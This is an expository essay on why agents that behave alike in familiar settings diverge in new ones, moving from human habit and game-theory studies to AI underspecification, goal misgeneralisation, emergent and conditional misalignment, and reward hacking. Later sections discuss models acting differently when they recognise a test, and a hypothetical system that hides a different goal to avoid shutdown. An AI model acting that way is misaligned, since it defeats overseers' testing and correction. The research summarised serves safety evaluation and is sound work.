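Some people may have kept pressing because they thought the experimenter expected it, or because pressing carried no penalty, rather than out of habit. At the end of the Amsterdam experiment, the researchers told participants to respond only for the snack they preferred. Each picture then appeared 27 times, for less than a second. On average, participants pressed about 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other. A clear instruction was enough to almost eliminate the unwanted presses, even under time pressure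 and after three days of training.

Researchers disagree about what the failed replications mean. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes two other research groups' proposal that most people form a habit even after brief training, so more training can't add much. It instead attributes the apparent habits to a weak devaluation procedure, since experimenters can't force people to eat and participants may be unsure what the task is for. It used money instead of snacks to avoid these problems and again found no effect of training length. De Wit and colleagues suggest that people do form habits in these experiments but can easily override them, and that stress or distraction, such as scanner noise, might be needed to reveal them. They add that three days may be too short. In one diary study, people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254.

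In a second test for habits, responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it, so a goal-directed person should stop. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test did not reveal habits either (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

Two newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* had participants play a phone game in their daily lives, and found that longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who got the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* also found an overtraining effect, using a computer task with several stages. The effect remained when the researchers kept only the last stage, but it was slightly less reliable. These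 results suggest that overtraining can produce habits in people, but only under conditions that researchers are still working out.

A change of context can also remove a habit's influence. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate. Someone who had watched them only in cinemas might have concluded that they didn't mind stale popcorn.

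### What players do and what they say they would do

In laboratory versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a computer usually continues the match after each round with a fixed probability. The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2011) set this probability at 1/2 or 3/4 and used people's choices to estimate how common various strategies were.

Their method starts with a list of candidate strategies. It assumes that each player follows one of them throughout, but makes occasional mistakes. In each round the player takes the action that the strategy prescribes with probability β, and the other action with probability 1 − β. Suppose a player's choices match strategy k in m rounds and differ from it in e rounds. If φ is the share of players who use strategy k, the probability of that player's record is

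the sum over all strategies k of φ × βᵐ × (1 − β)ᵉ

The researcher then looks for the value of β and the shares that make all the players' records most probable together.

This method cannot separate strategies that match the records equally well. If β is 0.95 and a player cooperates for ten rounds with a cooperative partner, the record has probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, under always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger alike. The record is evidence of the three strategies' combined share, but not of how that share is divided among them. If the partner then defects once, in round 11, and the player defects in round 12 and cooperates in round 13, tit for tat matches every choice and the other two strategies each miss one. The longer record is therefore 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable under tit for tat as under either of the others.

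Histories that distinguish tit for tat from grim trigger are rare. The partner must defect and then cooperate, and the match must last at least one more round. Only 25% of matches reach a third round when the probability of continuing is 1/2, and 56% when it is 3/4. A partner who always defects never cooperates, and partners who play tit for tat or grim trigger won't defect first against a player who starts by cooperating. In a population with only these three strategies and no mistakes, tit for tat and grim trigger players would therefore always make the same choices. Any evidence about the share of players using each has to come from mistakes or from players with less common strategies.

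Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked players for their strategies directly. Players specified what to do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, and a computer then played the plan for them. The plan affected their earnings, so they had a reason to take it seriously. In such a plan, tit for tat and grim trigger differ only in what to do after the player has defected and the partner has cooperated. Players have to specify this even if the situation never comes up.

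Most of the plans were "always defect", "tit for tat" or "grim trigger". Dal Bó and Fréchette also applied the statistical method to the players' choices, and its estimates matched the stated plans fairly well under some conditions. However, the method's success depends on which strategies are included as candidates. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) analysed one set of data from the 2011 experiment and estimated that 55% of players used tit for tat. Breitmoser (2015) estimated from the same data that 90% used a single strategy called *semi-grim*, which chooses partly at random. It usually cooperates after both players have cooperated and usually defects after both have defected. If only one player defected, it cooperates with a probability between those two, regardless of which player defected.

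These two estimates lead to different forecasts. Suppose a semi-grim player cooperates 40% of the time after a round in which only one player defected, whichever player it was. If only the partner defected, a forecast of defection would always be right for a tit-for-tat player but right only 60% of the time for the semi-grim player. If only the player defected, a tit-for-tat player would always return to cooperation, while the semi-grim player would usually defect again.

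Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, investigated the disagreement by letting players include probabilities in their plans. Most players used some randomness, but they used less as they gained experience, and moved towards tit for tat, grim trigger and always defect. If people generally learn the game this way, predictions should fail more sharply for experienced players than for beginners, as they did for the tea drinker who made no mistakes.

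Stated plans also have limits. Romero and Rosokha explain that experiments differ in how freely players can describe their strategies, and that some only let them choose from a list. A player whose real strategy isn't on the list has to pick another. Writing a plan may also make people think about situations they would otherwise have met unprepared, and then decide differently.

People who try to infer strategies from choices have biases. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants built simple models to explain the moves in a prisoner's dilemma. When several strategies fitted the moves equally well, they tended to choose one that punishes defection. If the player were an unconditional cooperator, they would wrongly expect it to retaliate after a defection.

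### Traits and situations

Personality psychologists have long argued about a similar problem, though they usually study averages instead of single choices. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that traits such as honesty or aggressiveness only weakly predict what people do from one situation to another. A child who cheats on a test, for example, may not lie at home. Correlations between behaviour in different situations were rarely above about 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the differences between people.

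Seymour Epstein (1979) replied that a single action is an unreliable measure, much like a single question in an exam, and that averages over many occasions are far more stable. A standard formula shows how large the difference can be. If the correlation between any two days is r, the correlation between two averages of n days each is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between single days is 0.25, the correlation between two 14-day averages would be 0.82. Epstein found a similar increase when he compared averages of people's daily behaviour and feelings.

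Both claims can be true because they concern different predictions. Someone's average friendliness over two weeks is a fairly good guide to their average over the next two, if their life stays much the same. It may not predict how they will behave at one particular party. Averaging over more days gives no information about situations that none of those days included.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda (1995) proposed that people are consistent in a different way, through stable *if-then* patterns. Shoda, Mischel and Wright had recorded how each child at a summer camp reacted to events such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. Children with similar overall levels of aggression could have quite different patterns, which were partly stable over the summer.

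Suppose one child reacts aggressively to 40% of teasing and never to warnings, while another reacts aggressively to 40% of warnings and never to teasing. If teasing and warnings are equally common, both children react aggressively 20% of the time, so an observer who records only the total can't tell them apart. At a new school where 90% of these events are warnings, the first child's rate falls to 4% and the second's rises to 36%. An observer who had recorded reactions to teasing and warnings separately could have predicted both rates, as long as each child kept reacting to each type of event as before.

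## Do trained AI systems that behave alike come apart in new contexts?

AI systems that score almost identically on familiar tests can behave very differently on unfamiliar ones, even if the same procedure produced them. Researchers can study this more directly in them than in children at a summer camp, because they can train a hundred copies of a system on the same examples, vary one detail, and ask every copy the same questions.

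### A hundred copies of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this with 100 copies of BERT, a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text). All the copies started from the same trained model and then went through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in their random seeds.

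On 9,815 new questions of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. All 100 copies answered the same 6,526 questions correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of questions designed to detect shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This often works, but it wrongly implies that if the doctor visited the lawyer, the lawyer visited the doctor. On questions that swap the subject and object in this way, the copies scored between 0% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Across all the word-overlap questions on which the shortcut fails, scores ranged from 5% to 55%. The copies' scores were reasonably consistent on the other five main categories in HANS.

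An observer who had tested one copy thoroughly could predict another copy's score on ordinary questions to within about a percentage point, but would know very little about how the other copy would handle a swapped subject and object. The copies did disagree on about 7% of the ordinary questions, but this hardly affected their scores, so nobody choosing a copy by its score would have noticed.

Earlier experiments had found similar differences, but in artificial tasks where researchers had deliberately left certain cases out of the training examples. In one experiment that McCoy and colleagues review, 50 copies of a network all scored above 99% on familiar examples, but their scores on one unfamiliar set ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. The BERT experiment instead used ordinary sentences that nobody had selected to be ambiguous.

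McCoy and colleagues think that training can end at many settings that fit the data about equally well, and that BERT's inductive bias is too weak to favour one consistently. One can picture training as a search for low ground, where position stands for the model's settings and height for its error. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies that used sentence structure ended up in a separate valley from those that relied on shared words.

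Some differences between copies' test scores arise by chance from the questions a particular test includes. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuned copies each of a smaller and a larger BERT model. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of the copies' true accuracy was only 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation in its scores came from real differences in accuracy. Chance in the choice of questions cannot explain a range from 0% to 66%, since even a test of 100 independent questions would have a standard error of at most 5 points.

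### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the same problem in systems similar to those companies use. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many models that do about equally well on new data similar to the training data. Underspecification matters when those models behave differently in other contexts.

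They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which the training data reward the wrong strategy. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, so a model trained on such photographs will score best if it relies on the ink. Every copy should then have the same fault. If the procedure is underspecified, by contrast, a model with the right strategy may score just as well as the others, and which one the developer gets can depend on the seed.

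To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a stronger one. They compared the copies' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, with their accuracy on distorted versions of those pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

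| Pictures | ResNet-50 average | ResNet-50 deviation | BiT average | BiT deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies differed from each other about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, while changing the brightness had little effect on how much they differed. On ObjectNet, the copies had similar average scores but often gave different answers for the same picture. Two copies disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures of the same types of object. For BiT, disagreement rose from 9% on the ImageNet pictures to 25% on ObjectNet.

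These results are compatible with the straight lines that relate accuracy on familiar pictures to accuracy on new ones across thousands of image classifiers. Those classifiers differ widely in their accuracy on familiar pictures. The ResNet-50 copies all have nearly the same accuracy on familiar pictures, so a line would predict nearly the same accuracy for all of them on pixelated pictures.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. The smaller number of pictures from the new camera was unlikely to explain this. Two copies gave about equally reliable risk estimates for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed clearly on the new one. The evidence was weaker for a similar system that classifies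 skin conditions. Its accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than overall, but this looked like more than chance for only one of the four types tested.

Language models that perform a task almost equally well can also differ in bias. Fine-tuning each of five versions of BERT 20 separate times produced a hundred models that could work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But the correlation between a model's tendency to link a profession with women and the real share of women in that profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so accuracy alone didn't reveal how strongly a model relied on gender.

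### The coin at the end of the level

A classifier only gives answers, so it may be unclear whether a wrong answer reflects a different aim or a lack of ability. The distinction is clearer in a system that has to move around and complete tasks. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the difference in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

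Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 100,000 different levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent became good at reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

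Before the change, the agent's behaviour fitted at least three goals: reach the coin, reach the wall, or go right. The new levels showed that it was not simply pursuing the coin, but the other two goals still fitted. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

Part of the agent appeared to have learned something else. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the character stood just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. Someone who predicted the agent's moves from these estimates would therefore have expected it to stop at the wall.

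The CoinRun agent behaved this way consistently across random seeds, unlike the copies of BERT, which behaved differently from one another. An observer who had watched one CoinRun agent in the new levels could have predicted the others quite well, even though all of them were failing at the intended task. Ambiguous training therefore doesn't always make copies diverge. If the learning method has a strong enough bias, they can all learn the same unintended goal.

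When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often in the new levels. A level with a misplaced coin is a separating situation because an agent that always goes right loses reward in it. More variety was needed in a maze game where the cheese had always been in the top right corner. Agents still headed for the corner after training with the cheese anywhere in a small region around it, and they stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large.

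In another game, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. In a further game, agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though they needed only half of them.

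Langosco and colleagues call these failures goal misgeneralisation, because the agents remained competent. They also tested a method for telling such an agent from one that has broken down. The method compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed rules about what to do in front of a wall or an empty square. On artificial paths through a grid, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

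Later work suggests that the CoinRun result was less inevitable than it seemed. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent learned to go for the coin after further experience in levels with randomly placed coins, even though it received no reward information there. The original rewards still fit both goals, but the agent had now encountered some situations in which the goals required different actions.

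### Goals in other environments

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They also added that a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is still capable of the intended task in the new context.

The main example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, in a simulated world where another player often showed it the way. The agent learned to follow that player. When the other player visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs showed that it was losing points. When its view was turned upside down instead, it got stuck near the edge of the map. The agent failed in both cases, but it lost more points in the first, where it still acted competently.

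An agent can also change its own context. In another of their games, agents collect apples and pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained only on the first 25 steps of the game, when monsters are almost always around. In longer games it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100 steps, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

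The language model Gopher made a similar mistake without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed it ten conversations in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown letters before working out a sum. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when a sum had none, as in 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question before answering".

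More recently, Brown and Young (2026) tested such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

The agents' training gave them no reason to have consistent preferences among these objects, but they mostly did. For each agent, Brown and Young scored the objects based on some of the agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object it would choose more often in each remaining pair. These predictions were right about 90% of the time. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Features of the first target often remained attractive after the agent had trained on a second target without them, so two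 agents that were both good at finding the same final target could have different preferences elsewhere. Predictions for these agents would fail systematically, so it may be possible to predict the failures from the agents' training history.

### Narrow training, broad change

Current language models can do many more things than a maze agent, so training on one task leaves more of their behaviour unobserved. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers each contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

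The fine-tuned model also answered differently on subjects unrelated to code. On a set of open questions, such as what to do when bored, 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, which here means harmful, malicious or hostile to people. It sometimes gave dangerous advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers have found it after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of data.

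Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned. They explain this by proposing that a model learns from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself. A model that writes a security flaw because a teacher wants an example can produce exactly the same program as one that wants to harm the user, but the two would probably answer other questions very differently.

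The choice of test can also hide the difference. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, as the original model did. Models that Betley and colleagues had trained to comply with such requests answered them but showed no broad misalignment. Anyone judging the models by their refusals would therefore have picked the wrong one as likely to give malicious advice to an innocent user.

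Some questions drew more misaligned answers than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its later scores. They also tried different training schedules, looking for a version that had learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples. In this experiment, at least, the outcome seems to have depended less on luck than it did for BERT.

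### Normal until a cue appears

Betley and colleagues noticed that misalignment was more common when a question resembled the training data, for example when the model had to write its answer as code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) then found models that looked normal on the standard questions and became misaligned only when a question resembled their training data in such a way.

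In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous. Dishes with fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and other dishes were safe. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. Slight changes to the questions led to some misaligned answers. When a user was bored on a road trip, none of the answers were misaligned, but when the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7% were. When a question about making money quickly mentioned the maritime industry, the rate rose from 0% to 4.3%.

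They had sampled 100 answers to each of eight standard questions, but even many more samples would have given no information about fishing trips.

Other experiments trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, on the two in succession, or on insecure code presented as educational. The cue was an instruction to format answers as code in the first two cases and a statement that the task was for a class in the third.

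| Training | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
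| Insecure code for educational purposes | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The educational models had seemed unaffected in the original study. GPT-4o, though, hardly showed the effect with educational code, at 0.3%. Training on conversations afterwards reduced the difference much more than mixing them in, but did not quite remove it.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit harmful training data either by changing its general tendencies or by behaving harmfully only when it sees features of the training examples, such as a code template. Ordinary conversations in the training data discourage the general change but not the conditional behaviour.

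This also explains why a small amount of variety helped so much in CoinRun, while four times as many safe recipes as poisonous ones did not fully protect GPT-4o. When the coin was misplaced, going right and getting the coin required different moves, which separated the two goals. The safe recipes ruled out a strategy of poisoning everything, but none of them contained fish, so a strategy of causing harm whenever the sea comes up still fitted all the recipes.

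Developers sometimes try to prevent emergent misalignment by adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem requested. This method, called *inoculation prompting*, is meant to make the model less likely to become malicious in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that it worked on standard questions, but that the instruction could later trigger misaligned answers. After GPT-4.1 had learned to give false answers to trivia questions under such an instruction, repeating the instruction made 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when the false answers in the training data came from GPT-4.1 itself instead of another model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier version of the experiment.

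The cues that trigger a trained behaviour can be hard to guess. In one experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 learned to answer some questions as Hitler would when instructed to adopt an unexpected character. The copies on which the method worked claimed to be Hitler almost every time they were given this instruction, while most copies never or hardly ever did so without it. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told to be funny while roleplaying, or even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. Depending on the random seed, copies told to be funny gave Hitler's name between 0% and 90% of the time. Training with a different instruction produced copies that reacted only to very similar wording, so the results depend heavily on details.

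### Being tested as a context

The standard questions in these experiments are a context, as is any safety test, and an AI system may behave differently outside a test simply because the test lacks something that ordinary use contains. Dubiński and colleagues describe an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their coding tasks were scored also became misaligned in other ways. Further safety training with chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on tests in which the models carried out tasks on their own.

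None of this requires the model to know that it is being tested. But a capable system might recognise a test, and the move from testing to use would then itself be a change of context. Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary systems. One does its task as its designers intended. The other has a different goal but knows its designers may shut it down if it behaves badly. The two behave identically throughout training.

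Such recognition could distort a test. Suppose a system behaves badly in 2% of the situations it takes for ordinary use and never in those it takes for tests. If it mistakes 5% of ordinary use for a test, it behaves badly in 0.95 × 2%, or 1.9%, of ordinary use.

| Share of tests the system recognises | Bad behaviour in tests | Bad behaviour in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.9% |
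| 90% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 1.9% |

If the system recognises 90% of tests, the tests understate the problem by a factor of almost ten, and if it recognises all of them, no number of tests will reveal it. Tests can also overstate the problem, because a system that takes a test for a game or a piece of fiction might behave worse in it than it would with a real user.

To find out whether recognising a test changes what a system does, an evaluator has to compare its behaviour in tasks that differ only in how much they look like tests, much as Dubiński and colleagues compared a road trip with a fishing trip. If the system correctly answers a question about whether a conversation looks like a test, that shows only that it can tell when asked. It may never consider the question otherwise. Counting how often the system mentions a test in its written reasoning can miss cases where it recognises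 a test without writing so, and the count can be high even if recognition doesn't affect behaviour. If the comparison finds no difference, that result covers only the signs of testing that the evaluator thought to vary.

### Did researchers build the failures in?

Many of these failures occurred because researchers arranged the training to allow them. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the same corner of every training maze, and Dubiński and colleagues wrote the poisonous recipes themselves. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples. Such examples can prove that a competent system may pursue the wrong goal in a new context, but they provide little evidence of how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice, because their failure rates depend on how they were designed.

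Other cases came from more ordinary training. Nobody arranged for BERT's training sentences to be ambiguous, and the retinal system used real photographs from clinics. The agent that Shah and colleagues describe following the other player around the spheres came from a separate project on how agents learn from each other, and its developers had not intended it as an example of failure. The models that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied had gone through a realistic process of reinforcement learning and safety training.

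InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave a user detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative whatever the question, because most of its training questions were innocent. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first. If they preferred such advice, the model was doing what it had been rewarded for in training, so this would not be a case of behaviour diverging in a new context.

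The ordinary cases are stronger evidence that underspecification arises without anyone planning it, but most still used tests chosen to expose a difference. HANS consists of sentences that make a shortcut fail, and the misleading player among the spheres was also chosen deliberately. On many less selective changes of context, accuracy falls by a moderate and predictable amount. A new camera in a clinic is closer to what a system would encounter in use, and the copies differed measurably in that test, though far less than the copies of BERT did on swapped subjects and objects.

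To find out how common such failures are, Shah and colleagues propose listing the features that stayed the same throughout a system's training, changing each one, and counting how many of the changes lead the system to pursue the wrong goal. One of their examples is the absence of a pandemic. A scheduling assistant trained before 2020 might have learned to book restaurants only when people wanted to meet in them, or to book them regardless. Users would have had no reason to wonder which until the spring of 2020, because both goals would have led to the same bookings.

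## How does the way an agent learned affect how sharply prediction fails?

Suppose a company had trained a hundred copies of the scheduling assistant before 2020, on data that fitted both strategies for booking restaurants. The data determine which strategies are equivalent, but how many copies learn each one depends on the learning method, which includes the system's design, the training algorithm, the length of training and the random seed.

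In the spring of 2020, an observer forecasts that every copy will keep booking restaurants. The table shows three ways the copies might have turned out.

| What the copies do in the new context | Average accuracy of the forecasts | Copies for which over 90% of forecasts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All of them always book | 100% | 0% |
| Half always book and half never do | 50% | 50% |
| Booking rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 10% |

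If training nearly always produces the same strategy, predictions can stay accurate when the context changes. If it produces two opposite strategies equally often, the observer is always right about some separately trained copies of the agent and always wrong about the others. If the copies learn many different strategies, average accuracy is no better than with two, but predictions about a typical copy are still partly right, so they fail less sharply.

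The first case helps only an observer who knows which strategy the training favours. The CoinRun agents consistently ran past the coin, so someone who assumed they wanted it would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) measured how learned strategies varied across 270 small transformers (the network design behind most current language models). They trained the transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted all the training examples. The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right.

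The string "(())()" is true by both rules, and "(()((" is false by both. But "())(()" is true by the counting rule and false by the nesting rule, because its third bracket has no opening bracket to match. Li and colleagues kept all strings like this last one out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as a test. They scored each model by the percentage of these strings it labelled false, so a model that counted would score 0% and one that followed the nesting rule would score 100%.

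All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. They differed in their random seeds, their number of layers, and their *weight decay*, a training setting that pulls a model's learned numbers towards zero unless they help it perform. The number of layers and the weight decay strongly affected which rule a model followed.

| Layers | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
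| 1 | Some count, others go by the first bracket | All count |
| 2 | Most lean towards nesting | More consistently towards nesting |
| 3 | Widely scattered | Still varied, but more of them count |

All 60 one-layer models with weight decay labelled every test string true, so an observer who knew only that a model had one layer and weight decay could have predicted all 1,000 of its answers. Most of the same forecasts would have been wrong for a two-layer model, since the most common score among those models was about 90%. With the strongest weight decay, all the two-layer models leaned towards nesting.

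No one-layer model learned the nesting rule. About a dozen of those trained without weight decay instead labelled a test string true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. These models scored about 55% because 55% of the test strings began with a closing bracket. They gave almost identical answers to each other, so they were not guessing, although their score was close to what guessing would produce.

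The models cannot have used this first-bracket rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on. In support of this, many one-layer models judged by the first bracket for part of their training, and only models without weight decay still did so at the end.

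Of the 90 three-layer models, 20 scored below 10%, 13 scored at least 90%, and 57 scored in between. An observer who forecast the same answer for every test string would have been partly right and partly wrong about most of these models.

Weight decay is a form of *regularisation*, which discourages a model from becoming more complicated than its task requires. It made models of the same depth more alike, but it pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting and two-layer models towards nesting. Which rule is simpler therefore seems to depend on the model that carries it out.

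Scores also depended on chance. Changing only the initial settings or the order of the training examples often moved a model's score by 10 points or more, and in extreme cases by over 90. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory, were more consistent. Every LSTM that mastered the familiar strings scored above 60% on the test, so none of them had learned to count.

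The length of training mattered too. Models that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had mastered the familiar strings, so the change didn't show in their accuracy on those strings. The rats' switch from relying on places to relying on turns was equally hard to detect from their ordinary runs.

These were tiny models on an artificial task, and Li and colleagues caution that random variation may matter less in larger ones.

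### Average results and worst cases

The bracket models' training data contained no separating examples. When training includes a few, the outcome depends on how much the learning method penalises rare failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared two objectives for reinforcement learning in games with many levels.

Training usually maximises *expected value*, the average reward over the training levels. The alternative uses expected regret, which here means the gap between the best possible average reward on a level and the agent's own. *Minimax expected regret* training looks for the policy with the smallest gap when an adversary chooses, for each policy, the levels that make the gap largest.

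Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so both theorems require only a policy within some tolerance ε of the best. They concern an intended goal and a wrong goal that mostly call for the same actions. In each separating level, an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still fall short on the intended goal by more than some amount C. In the other levels, any policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the intended one. Separating levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels in the new context.

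Theorem 1 covers expected value, with total rewards between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy performs well enough to pass in training but pursues the wrong goal perfectly in the new context, where it falls short on the intended goal by more than β × C.

Theorem 2 covers minimax expected regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its result on the intended goal in the new context is also within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of levels that context contains.

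For example, suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and 0 otherwise, and training may stop once its average reward is within 2% of the best possible average, which is 1. The cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training levels and somewhere else in 1%. A mouse that always runs to that corner averages 0.99, so training may stop there. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the new levels, the same mouse averages only 0.1.

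Under the regret objective, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese outside the corner. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 1 in those levels, far above 0.02, so it fails. A mouse that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any mouse that passes must therefore have a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, including the new ones.

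Raising the share α of separating levels also helps under the usual objective, but only gradually. A mouse that always gets the cheese in ordinary levels can still ignore the cheese in a fraction ε/α of the separating levels and stay within the tolerance ε.

| Separating levels in training | Average loss for always running to the corner | Separating levels in which a passing mouse may ignore the cheese |
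|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | all |
| 2% | 0.02 | all |
| 5% | 0.05 | up to 40% |
| 10% | 0.10 | up to 20% |

Theorem 1 shows only that training might produce the corner-running mouse. Whether it does depends on the training method's inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out. Theorem 2 holds whatever the bias, because the adversary in effect changes the data until the two strategies are no longer equivalent and the wrong one no longer passes.

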